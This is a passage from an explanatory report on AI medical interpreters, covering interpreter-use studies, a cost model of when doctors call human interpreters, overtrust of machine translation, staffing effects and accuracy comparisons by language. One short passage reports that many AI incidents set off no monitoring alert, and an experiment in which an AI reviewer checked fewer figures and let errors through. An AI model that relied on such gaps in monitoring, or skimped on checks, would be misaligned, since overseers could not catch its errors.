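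The hospital paid $28,001 for the eight months of calls, at $0.99 a minute, and the vendor supplied the phones free. Karliner, Pérez-Stable and Gregorich estimated that the phones averted 119 readmissions and saved $161,404 a month, but this doesn't fit their data. They counted 365 eligible discharges of patients with limited English in the period, so a fall of 4.4 percentage points in the readmission rate is about 16 readmissions. At their cost of $11,086 per stay, 16 fewer readmissions would save about $177,000, or just under $19,000 a month after paying for the calls. If the phones caused the fall, they would still have saved several times what the calls cost.

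After a later introduction of bedside phones, in 2012–13, patients reported that professionals interpreted 40% of consent discussions for surgery and other procedures, up from 30%, so most still took place without a professional. Use at discharge did not rise (15% before, 7% after, a difference that could be chance). *The Impact of Limited English Proficiency on Healthcare Access and Outcomes*, a scoping review, reports a larger improvement in consent itself, with the share of patients who met the criteria for adequately informed consent rising from 29% to 54%.

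### Education or a faster connection?

None of these studies can show whether doctors need persuading or just need a quicker way to connect. A trial called mVOCAL compares education with quicker access. Lion, Zhou and colleagues (2023) describe the plan in *A sequential, multiple assignment randomized trial comparing web-based education to mobile video*. They planned to recruit 55 clinicians from three to five primary care organisations around Seattle and randomly assign each to one of two groups. One group gets ten interactive online lessons on why and how to use interpreters. The other can call a video interpreter from their own phone or tablet, without having to find a shared device. Both keep their usual access to interpreters.

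After nine months, the third of clinicians in each group who use interpreters most continue with their current strategy. The researchers randomise the rest again, either to do the same or to add the other strategy. This tests whether clinicians who don't respond to one strategy respond to both. After another nine months, everyone gets both, and for the next nine months the team tracks what clinicians choose to use. This last phase is the closest to optional escalation in ordinary practice.

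The main outcome is whether each visit with a patient who uses another language has a matching invoice from an interpreter company. An invoice is better evidence than a doctor's memory, though it doesn't show how much of the visit the interpreter covered. The team also checks whether patients can name the diagnosis the doctor wrote down. Every clinician gets one of the two strategies from the start, so the trial will give clearer evidence about which works better than about how much either improves on doing nothing.

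An earlier trial by the same team explains the interest in personal phones. Among 249 Spanish-speaking families in an emergency department, those assigned to video interpreting had a professional interpreter more often than those assigned to telephone interpreting. But half of the interactions the team recorded still had no professional interpreter, and 43% of clinicians reported trouble reaching one. Having to find and set up a shared device may be part of the reason.

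Syfrah (2022), a website that republishes trial registrations, lists September 2025 as the end of data collection for mVOCAL's main outcome and August 2026 as the expected end of the study. The team does not appear to have published results yet.

### Who pays, and who loses the time

American law requires any organisation that receives federal money to provide interpreters free to patients but does not fund the service, so the hospital or clinic pays. Other countries divide the costs differently, which helps to separate the effect of the fee on interpreter use from the effect of the delay in getting an interpreter.

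In Australia, the federal government pays for professional interpreters in general practice, so they are free for doctors and patients. A 2011 estimate put their use at about 1% of consultations with patients with limited English. Saito, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Response to language barriers with patients from refugee background in general practice*, studied 31 practices in areas where many refugees settle. All but one had registered with the free service, but only 48% used it. Many of the doctors spoke a language their patients spoke, which explains some of the gap. Others objected to the time that consultations with an interpreter took, which the national insurance scheme did not specifically pay for.

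Saito and colleagues randomly chose 17 of the practices to get help first. An outside nurse or doctor experienced in refugee health visited and phoned to help staff record patients' languages and organise interpreters. Interpreter bookings rose from 101 to 174 in these practices and from 42 to 45 in the other 14. The relative gain in the first group was large, but it started from a low base, and 174 bookings is only about ten per practice. The share of doctors in this group who named cost as a barrier, although the service was free, fell from 17% before the visits to zero afterwards.

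British Columbia's little-used funding for family doctors supports the same conclusion, as do interviews at the French Office of Immigration and Integration, whose doctors and nurses carry out compulsory medical checks on migrants. Brown, Roucoux and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the limitations of language interpretation*, interviewed 20 of them. Most knew they could use telephone interpreters, but only one had. They thought the service would be slow, complicated and expensive, often because of what colleagues had told them. One nurse asked whether it wouldn't be quicker to fetch "the interpreter next door".

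Norwegian and Austrian hospitals pay for interpreters from their own budgets, and patients pay nothing. Feiring and Westdahl (2020), in *Factors influencing the use of video interpretation compared to in-person interpretation*, interviewed 15 managers and staff at one hospital in each country. Staff knew the price and some tried to save money, but they treated the budget as flexible. A manager said it made no sense to save on an interpreter if the patient then had to come back. These interviews can't measure how many calls a lower price would add, but they suggest that the fee seldom determines whether staff call an interpreter.

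Price matters more when it determines whether an organisation has a service at all. A Canadian health system bought telephone interpreting in bulk for all its sites, at its own expense. In a survey of 127 staff, reported in Gutman and colleagues' review, the share who used other clinicians as interpreters fell from 35% to 16%, and the share who asked patients to bring their own interpreters fell from 11% to 4%. The staff volunteered and reported their own behaviour, so the true change may be smaller.

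Fees for patients would probably work in the other direction, since the mere fear of a bill put off some patients in Basel.

Hospitals could also pay doctors to call interpreters. An American children's ward added interpreter use to an existing bonus scheme for doctors, and documented use rose from 64% to 98%. But the ward also trained its staff, bought more video units and gave interpreters a daily list of rounding times, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the bonus.

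A cheaper AI interpreter saves money for the hospital, which chooses the equipment in the room, but it changes little for a doctor who never saw the bill for interpreting.

### Laws, forms and bookings

A legal duty alone has not made interpreter use routine. Lion and colleagues cite American studies in which 17% to 45% of acute care patients who needed a professional interpreter had one at all, despite federal and state mandates. Massachusetts has given emergency patients with limited English a specific right to a professional interpreter since 2001. A year later, Ginde, Clark and Camargo interviewed patients at four emergency departments over two 24-hour periods (*Language Barriers among Patients in Boston Emergency Departments*, 2008). Their survey can't isolate the law's effect because it has no figure from before the law for comparison.

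Hospitals can enforce a rule at the moment of care, which legislators can't. An American emergency department in Gutman and colleagues' review first gave doctors an optional standard phrase for recording interpreter use in their notes. Documented use rose from 35% of visits to 43%. The department then required doctors to fill in the field before they could finish the note, and documented use reached 97%.

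That figure covers only the interpreter use that doctors documented. A compulsory field might prompt doctors to call an interpreter, or it might just prompt them to record a short call they would have made anyway. In the same department, documented use during procedures reached only 35%, so having a professional interpreter at some point in the visit did not guarantee having one during a procedure. In another emergency department, documented use rose from 20% to 32% after it added video units and a standard question about language, but the share of patients who said they always had a professional interpreter stayed at 54%.

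A rule is harder to satisfy with a token call when it is tied to a particular task. After one hospital required doctors to document interpreting on the surgical consent form, the documented rate of interpreting rose from 57% to 84%.

Other hospitals booked interpreters in advance instead of leaving the decision to the doctor. Among other changes, one American hospital phoned patients before clinic visits to confirm their language and book an interpreter. Interpreter use among patients on its diabetes register rose from 19% to 83%, according to records linked to visits. The interpreter was already there when the doctor came in, so the doctor would have had to send them away to go without one.

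Even the wording of the offer can affect how often clinicians use interpreters. In a small randomised trial with 55 Spanish-speaking patients, staff on morning rounds asked about interpreters in one of three ways. They used a professional interpreter in 64% of conversations when they asked "Would you like an interpreter?", in 82% when they first said that a free one was available, and in 100% when they asked which language the patient preferred for medical care.

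### What would a single tap change?

These effects use different measures, so the table is a rough guide to size, not a ranking.

| Change | What researchers counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video carts and a language test | Visits, by patients' reports | 57% | 66% |
| Phones at every bedside, 2008 | Calls per discharged patient | 1.7 | 7.9 |
| Phones at every bedside, 2012 | Consent discussions, by patients' reports | 30% | 40% |
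| Practice support with a free service | Bookings in 17 Australian practices | 101 | 174 |
| Optional phrase in the notes | Visits, by doctors' records | 35% | 43% |
| Compulsory field in the notes | Visits, by doctors' records | 43% | 97% |
| Interpreters booked before the visit, with other changes | Diabetes patients, by linked records | 19% | 83% |

Easier access multiplied interpreter calls on a ward where staff had barely used the phone, but increased them much less in a clinic where doctors already called for most patients. The share of visits with an interpreter changed most where staff had to account for the interpreter or where somebody had booked one in advance. Doctors' own records probably exaggerate the change where staff had to account for the interpreter.

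Clinicians often went without a professional interpreter even when one was easy to reach. With video carts in the clinic, 34% of eligible visits had no professional interpreter. When the doctor and patient shared no language, the figure was 24%, and in 59 of those 94 visits a relative interpreted instead. These patients were older than the ones who had a professional (75 against 69 on average) and had more illnesses, so doctors were not reserving professionals for the most complicated patients.

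A one-tap handoff from an AI interpreter would make it quicker to reach a human, but it would not make a doctor doubt a conversation that seems to be going well. The UCSF carts also had the advantage of often being in the room before the doctor started talking, whereas a doctor using the AI interpreter would have to decide to stop partway through and switch.

After the carts arrived, doctors used a professional interpreter in 30 of the 105 visits with a partial language match, or 29%. As a rough forecast, a handoff that led to the same rate would fall just short of the 33% needed in the invented clinic where the machine had replaced interpreters. It would still raise expert involvement in a clinic that had rarely called interpreters.

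Before modern AI, one American cancer clinic gave clinicians an app with ready-translated medical phrases and yes-or-no questions, plus a link that called a telephone interpreter. Calls rose from 0.15 to 0.26 per visit with patients who needed another language, then fell back. The phrases did not reduce calls, which counts against the fear that any cheap substitute reduces interpreter use. But calls were already rare, and a list of fixed phrases covers much less of a conversation than an AI interpreter can.

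Families can also start interpreter calls themselves. They know when they haven't understood, and they don't have a ward round to finish. Lurie Children's, a hospital in Chicago, put a video interpreter tablet in each intensive care room, with instructions in the family's main language, and encouraged families to start calls. *When Families Can Initiate Access to Interpreters in Pediatric Intensive Care* reports that families' communication time with the medical team doubled. The study compared families before and after the change without randomising them, so other changes on the unit may have contributed.

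## How does a cheap machine option change the decision to call an expert?

A doctor deciding whether to call an interpreter usually weighs the time it takes against the risk of a misunderstanding. An AI interpreter is quicker than a human one and should be more accurate than pointing and nodding. A small model with invented numbers shows how adding this option changes the number of calls, and why fewer calls can leave patients better or worse off.

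### A model of one decision

Suppose the doctor picks the option with the lowest T + eH, where T is the time the option takes, e is the doctor's estimate of the chance of a serious misunderstanding, and H is the harm the misunderstanding would do. T and H are both in minutes, so H = 50 means that preventing the misunderstanding is worth 50 minutes.

| Option | T | True e |
|---|---|---|
| Getting by | 0 | 0.30 |
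| AI interpreter | 1 | 0.10 |
| Professional interpreter | 6 | 0.05 |

A hypothetical clinic has 100 encounters between patients and staff who don't share a language. In 40, such as booking an appointment, a misunderstanding would do little harm (H = 10). H is 50 in another 30, 200 in another 20, and 1,000 in the last 10, such as consent to surgery.

Without AI, an encounter with H = 10 costs 0.30 × 10 = 3 if the doctor gets by without an interpreter and 6 + 0.05 × 10 = 6.5 with one, so the doctor gets by. At H = 50, getting by costs 0.30 × 50 = 15 and using an interpreter costs 6 + 0.05 × 50 = 8.5, so the doctor calls one. The doctor therefore calls an interpreter for 60 of the 100 encounters.

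With AI, the doctor no longer calls at H = 50, because the machine costs 1 + 0.10 × 50 = 6. At H = 200 it costs 21 and the interpreter 16, so the doctor still calls. In general, the doctor prefers the interpreter to the machine when H is above

T is 5 higher for the interpreter than for the AI, and e is 0.05 higher for the AI than for the interpreter, so the ratio of the two differences is 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100.

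The table compares five cases. The doctor chooses by belief, but the time, harm and total use the true error rates.

| Case | Calls to an interpreter | Time | Harm | Total true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | 360 | 895 | 1,255 |
| AI, judged correctly | 30 | 250 | 890 | 1,140 |
| AI, believed wrong 6% of the time | 10 | 150 | 1,090 | 1,240 |
| AI, believed as good as a human | 0 | 100 | 1,590 | 1,690 |
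| AI, judged correctly, but an interpreter now takes 15 because of staff cuts | 10 | 240 | 1,090 | 1,330 |

When the doctor judges the AI correctly, the number of calls halves and the total cost falls by 115. Gap-filling in the 40 simplest encounters accounts for 40 of this reduction, and substitution in the 30 encounters at H = 50 accounts for the other 75. Substitution doubles the expected harm to patients in those 30 encounters from 75 to 150, but saves 150 minutes.

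If the doctor believes the AI errs 6% of the time, the believed gap between machine and human error rates shrinks from five percentage points to one. The threshold for calling then rises from 100 to 500, and calls fall to 10. If the doctor believes the two are equally accurate, the doctor never has a reason to wait for the human.

If the AI's error rate really were 5%, making no calls would be the right choice, because using the machine for everything would have the lowest total cost, 895. A log showing no calls could therefore mean a total cost of either 895 or 1,690, depending on how accurate the machine is.

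Counting errors is also not enough, because harm can rise while errors fall. Without AI, the clinic can expect 15 misunderstandings, 12 of them in trivial encounters where the doctor got by without an interpreter. With the fully trusted AI, it can expect only 10, but harm rises from 895 to 1,590 because more of the misunderstandings happen in the gravest conversations.

The effect also depends on how the clinic behaved before. Suppose the doctor thinks that getting by goes wrong 15% of the time, when it actually goes wrong 30% of the time. Without AI, this doctor calls an interpreter for only 30 encounters, at a total cost of 1,450. If the doctor judges the AI correctly, adding it leaves the number of calls at 30 and cuts the total cost to 1,180, because the AI replaces only getting by. Many real clinics may be closer to this one, since clinicians already often skip interpreters.

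### Trusting the machine too much

If the doctor judges every option correctly and gives full weight to patient harm, adding an option can't make an encounter worse, because the doctor can ignore it. AI can do harm in this model only if the doctor misjudges it, undervalues the harm to the patient, or faces worse choices later because of its use.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how much time a worker loses by misjudging how often an AI's drafts contain errors. Checking drafts differs from calling an expert, but both take time and are meant to avoid errors. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, and missing one wastes 600. A worker who believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task but loses a net 33.5 minutes once missed errors are counted, provided the AI is unreliable enough to warrant some checking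 at both the actual and the believed error rate. A worker who overestimates the error rate by a factor of ten loses only about 7 minutes per task.

In the clinic, too, a doctor loses more by trusting the AI too much than by trusting it too little. A doctor who thinks it is as good as a human loses 550 compared with using it well, while one who distrusts it too much to ever use it loses the 115 it could have saved.

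Lijo also ran an experiment in which one AI checked figures in another's drafts. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment can't show how doctors would behave, but it shows that a false error rate alone can make work faster and worse, even without fatigue or pressure from waiting patients.

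Doctors could easily misjudge a machine's error rate, even from honest information. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) considers tools that are reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others that look similar. Users see the average quality but not the reliability on the task in front of them. Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 6.8 metres.

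A doctor who first tries the AI on easy conversations may instead overestimate its accuracy. Suppose the clinic's 10% average combined a 4% error rate in the 70 simpler encounters with a 24% rate in the 30 more serious ones. A doctor who used the AI only for the simpler encounters would see it do slightly better than a human interpreter. Using it for the other 30 would then seem sensible but would be a serious mistake. Gans finds that users who know where the tool is reliable can benefit from it even when using it without that knowledge would leave them worse off on average.

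People sometimes trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid online participants to judge whether statements were true, with help from an AI's estimate. The participants gave confident AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information. Seeing the predictions also made them try less hard, but this had only a small effect on accuracy. However, someone who reads an English statement has some independent information about whether it is true. A doctor who doesn't speak Cantonese has much less information about whether a translation from it is right, so these findings may not apply to medical interpreting.

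The same researchers estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o, the AI in their experiment, with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best policy would then send far fewer statements to people and be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. So a fall in the number of human decisions can be justified when the machine improves.

### Whose time, and whose harm?

Using the AI saves the doctor time, but the patient suffers most of the harm from its errors. If the doctor counted less than half of that harm, an encounter with H = 200 would fall below the threshold of 100, and the doctor would use the AI. The clinic would no longer make those 20 calls, even though the doctor knew exactly how often the AI was wrong.

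Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse this conflict between a worker and an institution in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. The worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. The institution loses more from a failure than the worker does. They prove that AI can then lower the worker's value to the institution, even if the worker is rational and judges the AI correctly. Workers who are bad at spotting AI errors are the most at risk, and a better AI can lead more of them to stop checking. This is worrying for interpreting, where the doctor usually can't read one side of the translation.

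In their model, small differences in ability can also move a worker abruptly from doing the task by hand to delegating all of it. In the clinic, a doctor who believes the AI is wrong 8% of the time calls an interpreter for 30 encounters, while one who believes it is wrong 7% of the time calls for 10. Real doctors differ in their beliefs, so calls would probably decline more smoothly across a hospital, but a slow improvement in the machine's reputation could still cause a sudden fall.

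Huang and colleagues used a clinician's diagnoses of 38 patients only to illustrate how real data could fit the model. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases (44.7%) when working alone and 15 (39.5%) with AI, and took about a third less time with AI. The two-case difference is far too small to show that AI made the clinician less accurate.

Older experimental evidence supports the general pattern. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters given a better AI assessed job applications less accurately than those given a worse one. Those with the worse AI spent more time on the applications and were less likely to accept its choice automatically. Athey, Bryan and Gans argue in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that an organisation that wants people to keep making an effort may choose to invest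 less in the AI's reliability. A hospital could hardly justify deliberately using a worse machine translator, so it would need another way to keep doctors attentive.

### Fewer calls, then fewer interpreters

In the fifth case, the doctor makes no mistake. The employer sees fewer calls and cuts staff, so the wait grows and using the AI at H = 200 becomes the sensible choice. The drop in calls can then seem to justify another cut. The total cost is 1,330, which is higher than before the clinic had AI.

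Removing the AI at that point would make things worse, with a total of 1,720 when interpreters take 15 minutes. The two problems also add up. If the doctor slightly overtrusts the AI, at a believed 6%, and interpreters take 15 minutes, nobody calls an interpreter and the total is 1,690.

If staff and demand shrank together, waits would grow, because a smaller team is less likely to have somebody free when a call comes in. Suppose ten interpreters handle 48 ten-minute calls an hour, which keeps them busy 80% of the time. Erlang C, the standard formula for call centres, gives an average wait of about 2 minutes. If demand halves and the employer keeps five interpreters, they are just as busy as before, but the average wait rises to about 5.5 minutes. With six interpreters it would be about 1.4 minutes, but each would be idle a third of the time, which a manager might see as waste.

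*Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) likewise describes how waits rise steeply as staff get close to full capacity, and how smaller services need proportionally more spare staff. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that AI can reduce the average human time per task and still lengthen the wait, because occasional rework makes task times vary more. An interpreting service could have this problem if the machine handled the short calls and passed long, complicated ones to human interpreters.

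A smaller pool of human interpreters should matter most for small hospital teams and rare languages. The 10 languages that LanguageLine's AI interpreter covers presumably have many human interpreters, so losing some may do little harm where the AI takes the most calls.

In a simulation in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 also reduced the time humans spent in control. Incidents rose from 5.05 to 6.20 when the AI started in charge, and by a similar amount when a human did.

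There is evidence that interpreting companies cut hours when demand falls, but none yet that AI caused the fall. According to Michigan Public's *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (2026), LanguageLine put interpreters on unpaid time off in 2025 after "lower-than-expected volumes". Yves Valerus, who interprets Haitian Creole, earned 18% less from the company than the year before. The company blamed industry-wide problems, including new government policies. It said its AI pilot covered routine tasks that its interpreters rarely handled. If so, the AI was mostly doing work that interpreters were not.

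Cuts may also make the remaining interpreters less accurate. Interpreters told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public, that their breaks between calls had shrunk from a minute or two to 15 seconds. Karolina Yermak, who interprets Russian for LanguageLine, blamed mistakes late in a shift on exhaustion from the pace of work (Thompson, 2026, *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*). If fatigue raised the interpreters' error rate in the model from 5% to 8%, the AI would become the better choice at H = 200 even with no extra wait (21 for the AI against 22 for the interpreter).

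These accounts come from workers trying to unionise, and neither article measures errors. The CWA union's survey, *LanguageLine Interpreters Speak Out*, reports an average wage of $20.19 an hour and high turnover. Interpreters who leave may not return when demand recovers. Anna Mancino, who had interpreted Polish for eight years, quit in 2025 because her income was too unstable.

Something similar happened at UCSF without AI. Center for Health Journalism's *Spanish Interpreters in San Francisco Juggle Heavy Work Loads* describes how the hospital let many contracted interpreters go when non-urgent care moved online in 2020. Few of them returned when patients did. By late 2025 the hospital had 14 interpreters, down from more than 30, and a hiring freeze. Many requests went unanswered, and doctors sometimes told an interpreter they were surprised anyone had come. Doctors who stop expecting an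 interpreter may also stop asking for one. Patients still had some expert help because UCSF relied more on video interpreters, though staff complained about the quality.

Over time, a machine could reduce the supply of expertise by taking away the work people learn from. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model people whose effort to solve their own problems also adds to shared knowledge. In their model, accurate AI advice improves each decision but reduces that effort. Past some level of accuracy, the shared knowledge can disappear, and more accurate AI can leave people worse off in the long run.

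*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that this collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply once the AI meets their immediate needs. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) makes the related argument that, for people who start their careers with the tool, deferring to advice that is usually right makes sense each time but removes the practice that forms experts. Whether this happens to interpreters depends on whether beginners learn on the simple calls that AI takes over. LanguageLine claims that its interpreters rarely handle such calls, which would weaken the concern if true.

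A company can add automation without cutting staff. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, model a company that can put a chatbot, human agents or both in front of its experts. In some of their examples, the company adds a chatbot and keeps its staff, who then serve customers better. A hospital could likewise let interpreters spend longer on difficult conversations. But it would have to keep paying for the time the machine freed, and the savings are often the reason for buying the machine.

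### Switching in mid-conversation

So far the doctor has chosen only once, at the start. But a conversation can become riskier as it goes on, and LanguageLine gives emotion, complex language and background noise as reasons. The doctor then has to compare the expected loss from carrying on, eH, with the expected loss from switching, 6 + 0.05H. At H = 50, switching is worthwhile once the chance of a misunderstanding passes 17%. If the doctor has to start again and the switch takes 10 minutes, the chance has to pass 25%, so a slower handoff makes it rational to continue with a more doubtful translation.

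Customers also dislike starting over with a second agent. In a survey by Dada and colleagues, they preferred a "warm" transfer, in which the first agent briefs the second, even if it meant a longer wait. Dada and colleagues note that chatbots usually can't provide a warm transfer.

The option of handing off to an expert later can itself reduce the use of experts. Suppose a doctor knows that the AI errs in 10% of encounters but expects to notice four errors in five and call an interpreter in time. Given that belief, starting with the AI is the best choice in all 100 encounters, even for consent to surgery. If the doctor actually notices only one error in five, they escalate 2 of the 10 encounters with errors and miss the other 8. The total cost is then about 1,400, compared with 1,140 for the same AI without a handoff. A doctor who knew they would notice so few errors would still call an interpreter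 from the start for the 30 most serious encounters, and the handoff would then reduce the total to about 1,110.

The 2% escalation rate in this example doesn't show whether the machine is reliable, because the rate would be the same if the machine had erred in only 2 encounters and the doctor had noticed both. Similarly, a fall from 2% to 1% could mean that the machine now makes half as many errors, or that doctors notice half as many. False alarms make the rate even harder to interpret, because a cautious doctor may escalate conversations in which nothing was wrong.

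The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety in other AI systems too. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that 19 of 36 verifiable public incidents triggered no monitoring alert, and people discovered them through audits, manual reviews or complaints. The collection favours incidents with documented harm, so the share may differ for AI failures in general.

To find out what a low escalation rate means, a hospital needs a bilingual person to check a random sample of the conversations that nobody escalated. The sample has to be large. In the example, about 8% of those conversations contain an error, but checking 30 and finding no errors would not rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. By a statistical rule that Lijo uses, the hospital would have to check about 300 conversations and find no errors to show that fewer than 1% contain one.

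### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the doctor compares the options every time, but many doctors in the interview studies didn't compare them at all, because they had a relative in the room or were used to getting by without an interpreter. Habit could make calls fall more slowly than the model implies when AI arrives, and recover more slowly if the AI turns out worse than expected. The model also assumes that the doctor knows H before the conversation, but the Brazilian patient's serious problem was discovered only after a student had called an interpreter.

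A doctor who expects to be blamed for a machine's mistranslation has more reason to call a human interpreter than one who expects the hospital or the vendor to take the blame. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* treats a doctor's choice between quickly confirming an AI's answer and making an independent diagnosis as partly a response to the liability contract. Two hospitals with the same software and equally skilled doctors could therefore have different escalation rates if their contracts differ.

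The model also leaves out patients' preferences. Some patients would accept a few more errors to avoid telling a stranger from their own small community about an illness, and others would wait an hour for a person they trust. A doctor who minimises T + eH could overrule either preference without asking the patient.

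## How do AI interpreters compare with professionals and with getting by?

The invented clinic had fixed error rates of 30% for getting by, 10% for the AI and 5% for a professional. Real error rates depend heavily on the language and on whether the AI is translating written text or live speech. In tests, AI did about as well as professionals in written Spanish, but in written Somali it made important errors in about seven times as many passages as they did. Researchers have rarely compared AI with getting by, although many patients would have no professional if they didn't use AI.

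### Errors that people make

*Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* describes a 2012 study by Flores and colleagues, who recorded 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to a paediatric emergency department in Massachusetts. Professionals interpreted in 20 visits, ad hoc interpreters in 27, and nobody in 10. Of the professionals' errors, 12% could have had clinical consequences, compared with 22% of ad hoc interpreters' errors and 20% of errors in visits without an interpreter. For professionals with more than 100 hours of training, the figure was 2%.

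These are shares of errors, not of visits, so they don't measure the risk to a patient. A group with a lower share could still do as much harm if it made more errors in total. The types of error also differed. "False fluency", the use of a wrong or non-existent word, made up 14% of professionals' errors and 32% of ad hoc interpreters' errors.

An earlier study of 13 recorded visits, by Flores and colleagues, shows how serious such errors can be. According to the review *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients*, interpreters left out questions about drug allergies and told a mother to put amoxicillin, an oral antibiotic, in her child's ears. Hospital interpreters also made errors, but those made by ad hoc interpreters were more likely to matter clinically.

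In that study, 63% of errors had a potential clinical consequence, far more than in 2012. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, a study in another emergency department, puts the share at about half and suggests that the results differ because the ad hoc interpreters were different kinds of people. It recommends that if a relative has to interpret, staff choose one who doesn't live with the patient, so that the relative adds less. Ad hoc interpreters therefore vary widely in ability, which makes it hard to say how good a machine has to be to improve on them.

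### One set of instructions in four languages

The clearest evidence on how AI accuracy varies by language comes from written text. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared professional translators with Microsoft's Azure AI Translator on 34 sets of instructions, each translated into four languages. Seattle Children's Hospital had given the instructions to families between May 2023 and May 2024.

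Azure AI Translator is a neural machine translation model, trained specifically to translate. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, handles language more broadly. The hospital tried both and chose the translation model, partly because its informatics leaders worried that a large language model might make things up. The study appeared in September 2025, so its results describe a system that is now more than a year old.

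The team divided the instructions into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. Other professional translators, who didn't know which version was which, scored the severity of the errors in each section. The team counted an error as clinically important if it could delay or impair care, or harm the patient. For example, "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry", and a warning to check a child's feeding tube referred to a "test tube".

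| Language | Sections with an important error, AI | Sections, professional | Whole instruction sets with an important error, AI | Whole sets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Families receive whole instruction sets, so the last two columns better reflect the risk they face. In Spanish, AI and professionals each made important errors in 10 sections, but the AI errors were spread across 8 sets and the professional errors across 4. That difference could be due to chance. More than half of the professionally translated Chinese sets contained an important error.

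Different people scored each language, so the table gives only a rough ranking of the languages. Stricter scoring might explain why Chinese did worse than Vietnamese, but it can't explain the Somali result, because the Somali scorers found important errors in only 13% of the sections that professionals interpreted.

The hospital had tried to improve the model by giving it existing professional translations. In a small preliminary test, this helped in Vietnamese but not in Spanish or Chinese, although the hospital had 1,917 Spanish documents and only 433 Vietnamese ones. Microsoft had not enabled the option for Somali, where improvement was most needed.

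### Better results in Chinese

*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, presented at a conference in May 2026, had much better results in Chinese. It tested Google Translate and GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, on 53 sets of instructions with the doctors' spelling mistakes left in. Professional medical interpreters scored the translations without knowing who or what had produced them.

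This was a non-inferiority study, designed to test whether the data could rule out either system being worse than professionals by more than a chosen margin of 0.5 points on a 5-point scale. Both systems were non-inferior on all four measures in Chinese. In Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese, they were non-inferior on every measure except fluency. The frequency of clinically significant errors did not differ significantly between the methods.

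The Seattle team's stricter margin of 0.2 doesn't explain the disagreement, because its Chinese translations would have failed on all four measures even with a margin of 0.5. The studies used different systems, texts and human translations. The emergency department study compared the AI with medical interpreters, who usually work with speech and may have been easier to match in writing than Seattle's professional translators.

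Kokorelias and colleagues describe a third test, by Kong and colleagues (2025), of GPT-4 and Google Translate. In Spanish and Chinese, more than 90% of sentences had no error that could affect the patient's understanding or the instructions. In Russian, the figure was about 89% for GPT-4 and 80% for Google. But patients read many sentences. If 90% of sentences were free of such errors and the errors fell at random, only about 12% of 20-sentence instruction sheets would have none (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

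### Speech from a script

The LingualAI trial used scripts in English and Spanish to test the whole process, from recognising speech to speaking the translation. Pairs of native speakers acted out 33 lines from three ear, nose and throat visits. LingualAI and certified interpreters translated the recordings, and nine bilingual clinicians rated the resulting audio on twelve 5-point scales.

Singh and colleagues set a non-inferiority margin of 0.30 points in advance. They subtracted LingualAI's average score from the interpreters' and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the difference. LingualAI counted as non-inferior on a scale only if the upper end of that interval was below 0.30.

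It passed on three scales, with gaps of 0.07 points for terminology, 0.13 for meaning and 0.14 for completeness. It narrowly failed on vocabulary and grammar, where the gaps were 0.18 and 0.21 but the intervals reached 0.32 and 0.34. It failed by more on cultural appropriateness (0.39), pacing (0.40), clarity (0.50), intonation and rhythm (0.59), and fluency (1.13). It also failed on overall quality (0.58) and on the raters' confidence in using the translation clinically (0.61).

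LingualAI therefore preserved the meaning of scripted speech almost as well as certified interpreters but sounded much worse. This matters because an accurate translation is little use to a patient who can't follow it. Clarity was one of the study's three primary measures, though Singh and colleagues treat the gap mainly as a problem of delivery.

LingualAI's passes are less certain than they look. The raters often disagreed; their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers tightened the margin to 0.20 and used only the two scenarios with the most ratings, LingualAI passed only on terminology. The researchers were also testing a system developed at their own university. On the other hand, raters may have recognised the synthetic voice and marked it down, which would make the AI look worse than it was.

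Average scores can also hide a rare but dangerous mistake. In *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, Hussein (2026) proposes that a hospital decide in advance which failures are critical and reject any system that has one, however good its average score. In Hussein's hypothetical example, a system misses a warning sign from a Somali-speaking patient recovering from surgery. Nobody has tested the proposal yet. A similar rule would still have made the LingualAI trial more informative, because an average of 4.70 out of 5 for meaning doesn't show how bad the worst translation was.

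### Speech from real visits

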